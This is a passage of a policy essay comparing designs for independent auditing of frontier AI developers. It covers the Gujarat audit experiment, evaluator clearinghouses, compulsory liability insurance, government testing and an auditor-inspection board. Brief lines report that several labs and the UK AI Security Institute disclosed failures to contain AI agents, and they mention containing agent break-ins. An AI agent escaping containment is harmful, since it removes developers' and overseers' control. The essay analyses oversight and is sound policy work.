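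| Re-checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning | A reputation for leniency would still win clients |
| Accuracy bonus, in the second year | The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | Nobody can measure accuracy without re-checks |

Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time and reported more pollution at those under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

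The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and almost all of it was at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over. Honest audits changed what plants did where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty, which is a bad sign for AI audit laws with small fines or none.

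The reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth about $7,300, by the researchers' own tentative estimate.

### Which reform did the work?

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have weaker evidence about two of them. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling but jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful. In the other group, auditors reported more accurately after the colleges had re-checked one of their clients. Neither comparison was randomized, so other causes are possible.

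A legislator who copied only the central fund might not get the same result, just as a flat subsidy did not help in Bova and colleagues' model.

The experiment also removed both the client's payment and the competition for clients, so it cannot show which had corrupted the audits. The result fits Scholl's claim that competing auditors put cost first. But the same private firms did much more honest work under different rules, so a legislator who accepts his diagnosis does not have to give up on private auditors.

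AI would be a harder case because a judgement about a model's behaviour is harder to re-check than a pollution reading. Random assignment would also waste time if every new auditor had to learn a developer's systems from scratch. Auditors of company accounts face a similar problem, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

### A clearinghouse to assign evaluators

In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a market for AI audits in which developers would not do this. Its Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, fund them with fees collected from the industry, and decide which auditor examines which developer. The government would oversee the auditing firms directly.

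Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a similar idea in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each leading company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. They estimate that each company would pay $10 million to $50 million, about what large American companies pay for financial audits. Assessors would have to switch to auditing another company after a set period.

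The money would help new auditing firms as well as protect old ones. Panellists in Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* said that demand for independent assurance was still too weak and that investors were hesitant to fund an unproven market. A clearinghouse could give a capable new firm its first audits even if no developer had heard of it.

This design addresses Scholl's claim about competition, because an auditor cannot win a client by promising to be quick. An auditor could still rush the work to keep more of a fixed fee. In Gujarat, the readings were re-checked to deal with this problem, and the clearinghouse would need a similar check.

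Developers could still put pressure on the clearinghouse by threatening to leave, since its fee would be optional. A compulsory fee would remove that threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each pay $30 million a year, and one threatens to leave because it dislikes its assigned auditor. The clearinghouse would stand to lose a fifth of its income, so its managers would have a reason to assign that developer a more agreeable auditor.

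Random assignment also needs enough auditors to draw from. If only four firms can do the work and two are excluded because they recently worked for the developer, the draw is between the other two, and the developer can guess which one it will get.

Politicians might capture the accreditation process instead. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators had been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has long supported work on AI safety. It is fair to ask about an evaluator's funders and beliefs, but an official could use the same question to shut out the evaluators most worried about catastrophes, or to admit only those. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and gives this as a reason to rely on outside bodies. But its clearinghouse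 would also have government overseers, so it would not escape the problem entirely.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

In AI Frontiers, Gabriel Weil proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead of letting them choose their own verifiers. The state would decide how much cover each developer needs and check that insurers can pay claims. Insurers would judge the developer's safety, using their own specialists or an outside evaluator. They would renew the policy each year and reassess the risk after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to let anyone download a model.

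An insurer that approves a dangerous developer may have to pay for the damage. Weil expects competition to reward accuracy, because an insurer that charges too much loses the client and one that charges too little loses money on claims.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also favours compulsory insurance but is much more worried about competition. Insurers entering a new market may charge too little to win customers and collect data. They may also spend too little on preventing accidents, because once they have made a client safer, a rival can offer it a lower price. Scholl makes a similar complaint about auditors.

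Trout wants a single specialised insurer instead. It could be a mutual owned by the developers, or a pool that the state forces insurance companies to form. The precedent is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its prices partly on what the inspectors find. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, but the company did not fund the research.

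The required policy would cover at least $2 billion of damage from specified catastrophes, and only a few frontier developers would have to buy it. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that cover of up to a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. Insurers would probably refuse to sell cover much beyond $500 million, so the state would have to help create the insurer.

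Developers could own the companies that insure them. Many large companies already have a "captive", an insurance company whose only customer is its parent, and a developer could use one to satisfy the law while keeping all the risk. Trout would forbid this. A mutual, which developers would own together, is less obviously compromised, because each developer would help pay for the others' accidents and would want them to be careful. But if courts judged carelessness by what the industry normally does, the members could limit what they owe by keeping normal practice undemanding.

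An insurer also loses money only when somebody wins a claim. It can reduce claims by making accidents rarer or by helping its client avoid blame, for example by having the client keep fewer records. Trout considers the second the most serious way that regulation by insurance can fail, and would discourage it with stricter liability, under which victims would not have to prove carelessness.

Insurance might not replace auditors either. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends licensing IVOs as one of four measures to help insurers. The auditor would then report to an insurer, which loses money if the audit is wrong.

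### Losses too large or too rare to price

Suppose a $2 billion policy is in force, a costly precaution would halve the chance of an accident, and the developer is legally responsible for all the damage. The figures below are invented.

| Damage | Chance of an accident, before and after | Expected saving for society | Expected saving for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 20, then 1 in 40 | $25 million | $25 million |
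| $20 billion | 1 in 100, then 1 in 200 | $100 million | $10 million |
| $500 billion | 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 2,000 | $250 million | $1 million |

The insurer has the right incentive for the smallest accident but almost none for the largest. A developer worth $100 billion would have far more money at stake in the $500 billion catastrophe than the insurer, so the insurer would add little to the developer's caution. Insurance helps most when the policy fully covers an accident that the developer is too small to pay for.

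Weil concedes that insurers would have no more at stake in extreme catastrophes than a paid auditor has, and limits his claim to the "insurable layer", the harms that private capital can pay for. For harms beyond that layer, he would make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, while the government monitored the dangers that premiums don't reflect. He also argues that many precautions work at both scales. Better containment of AI agents, for example, would help prevent both an ordinary break-in and a much worse one. This is plausible for security, but a developer could prevent most small accidents and still overlook a danger that had never caused one.

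Trout finds that insurers price the risk of rare disasters fairly well if they have thought about them. Two large cyberattacks in 2017 together caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32% of their premiums that year. Insurers did badly with dangers they had not imagined, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic, though Trout points out that governments did not foresee those either. Naming a danger can help even when nobody knows its probability, so he suggests requiring the insurer to search for new dangers.

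Insurers could price AI risks better with more information about accidents, and CSIS wants the government to start collecting incident reports. But GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that AI agents are becoming harder to insure, because their abilities seem to be growing faster than their reliability. Many businesses also rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. GovAI thinks policies covering billions of dollars are possible by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but the audit laws take effect well before then.

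Others would look for money outside the insurance industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the damages if one of them causes a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators must. Each would then have a reason to object to a rival's lenient auditor.

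The state could also be the insurer. Trout (2024) proposed charging developers a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used. The fee could discourage very large runs and pay for safety research. But if it depended on computing power alone, careful and careless developers would pay the same, so it would give nobody a reason to hire a stricter auditor.

For ordinary accidents, then, insurance is a good answer to Scholl's claim about competition, as long as insurers do not undercut one another. It is a weak answer for catastrophes, and it could also create a false sense of safety if people took "insured" to mean "safe".

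### Testing by government

CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain already test AI models. Government testers don't depend on client fees or compete with rivals for clients, so Scholl's claim about competition would not apply to them.

A Fathom speaker, according to Digital Watch, gave the familiar reply that government lacks speed and technical capacity. The point about technical capacity is partly right. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company Scale AI published a test of AI models' abilities in chemistry, made through a partnership with CAISI to help government agencies judge the risks. Government can use a company's test and still run it independently, but it would need staff who could judge whether the test was any good, particularly if the company also did business with AI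 developers.

Pay may be easier to fix than people assume. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre that would not be an ordinary government office and could compete with industry for staff. As an invented example, a centre with 100 testers, each costing $500,000 a year in total, would spend $50 million a year on them. At Koivula and Tlaie's rate, one to five large developers could cover that.

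Weil answers the whole objection by arguing that a government able to police private verifiers would need them much less. This argument is strong against relying on a licence alone, but weaker against a scheme like Gujarat's, where the re-checkers repeated only a fifth of the readings.

Government testers can be secretive. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported on a lawsuit against US agencies and on criticism that they had disclosed very little about how they test frontier models. The federal testing scheme under Executive Order 14409 uses a classified measure of hacking ability to decide which models it covers. An article in Tech Policy Press called this a good first step but asked for public definitions. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the details of a test for whether a model can help with an attack might help an attacker.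 But if nobody outside government knows what a test covered, the public cannot tell how much to trust a pass. Government testing therefore does not answer Scholl's point about false assurance, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against replacing verifiable evidence with "institutional faith".

Public testers could be captured too. An administration that wants to help a favoured company or win a technological race could press officials to approve a model. Testers might hope for jobs in the industry, and they would depend on developers' cooperation unless the law gave them a right of access.

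Government bodies can also have the accidents they are trying to prevent. The UK's AI Security Institute was one of four organisations, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, that disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the summer of 2026, according to LawAI (2026).

A government could test only for the dangers where secrecy matters most, such as help with biological weapons, and leave private auditors to check a company's security and management. This would use scarce official expertise where a lenient private audit could do the most harm.

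### A board to inspect the auditors

Whoever pays for audits, someone has to decide what counts as a good audit and identify the auditors who fall short. In company accounting, a public board has done this since the Enron scandal. A similar board for AI could write audit standards, inspect auditors' work, and suspend or fine auditors who do poor work. It could also rule on cases the standards don't cover and publish its reasons, so that other auditors could follow them.

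Two proposals for AI are modeled on FINRA, the brokerage regulator. The first is an independent regulator, which the Trump administration was reportedly considering in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop that proposal, according to anonymous sources mentioned by Faegre Drinker. The second, from Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, is a standards body funded by frontier developers, who could submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release.

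The article in Tech Policy Press objects that Hassabis's plan would place the measuring "inside the institutions being measured". Industry funding alone does not disqualify the plan, since FINRA's members fund FINRA too. But a brokerage firm must accept FINRA's oversight to do business with the public, whereas a developer that submits its models voluntarily can stop. A body that wants developers to keep participating therefore has much the same reason to please them as an auditor has to please its clients.

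An AI board would also have to re-check a larger share of audits than Gujarat's re-checkers did. If each plant had a one-in-five chance of a re-check, an audit team with the maximum of 15 plants had about a 96% chance of at least one. At the same rate, an AI verifier that wrote two reports a year would have only a 36% chance. To raise that to 95%, the board would have to re-check more than three-quarters of all reports. It could probably afford to, because there are so few frontier developers. If five developers each needed two reports a year and each re-check cost $1 million (these figures are again invented), re-checking every report would cost $10 million a year.

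Finding people to inspect AI audits is harder, because most of those qualified have worked for a developer or an auditor, or may want to. Koivula and Tlaie propose giving assessors a protected way to report attempts to interfere with their work, and punishing companies that retaliate. The board's inspectors would need the same protection.

Groups that write standards also have interests. AVERI, the nonprofit behind the four assurance levels, accepted a donation from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, according to Fortune (2026). AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, said the insurer considered audits useful for checking compliance with standards that the insurer was writing. An insurer has a better reason than a developer to want accurate audits, but it may prefer standards that suit its own policies.

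Inspection is a direct challenge to Scholl's "always", because it can leave an auditor worse off for being lenient even when the client is paying. A board could also address false assurance by forbidding auditors to issue a bare "pass" and requiring each report to begin with its level of assurance, the date its findings expire, and the dangers that nobody tested for. The other designs change who pays, which does not address false assurance.
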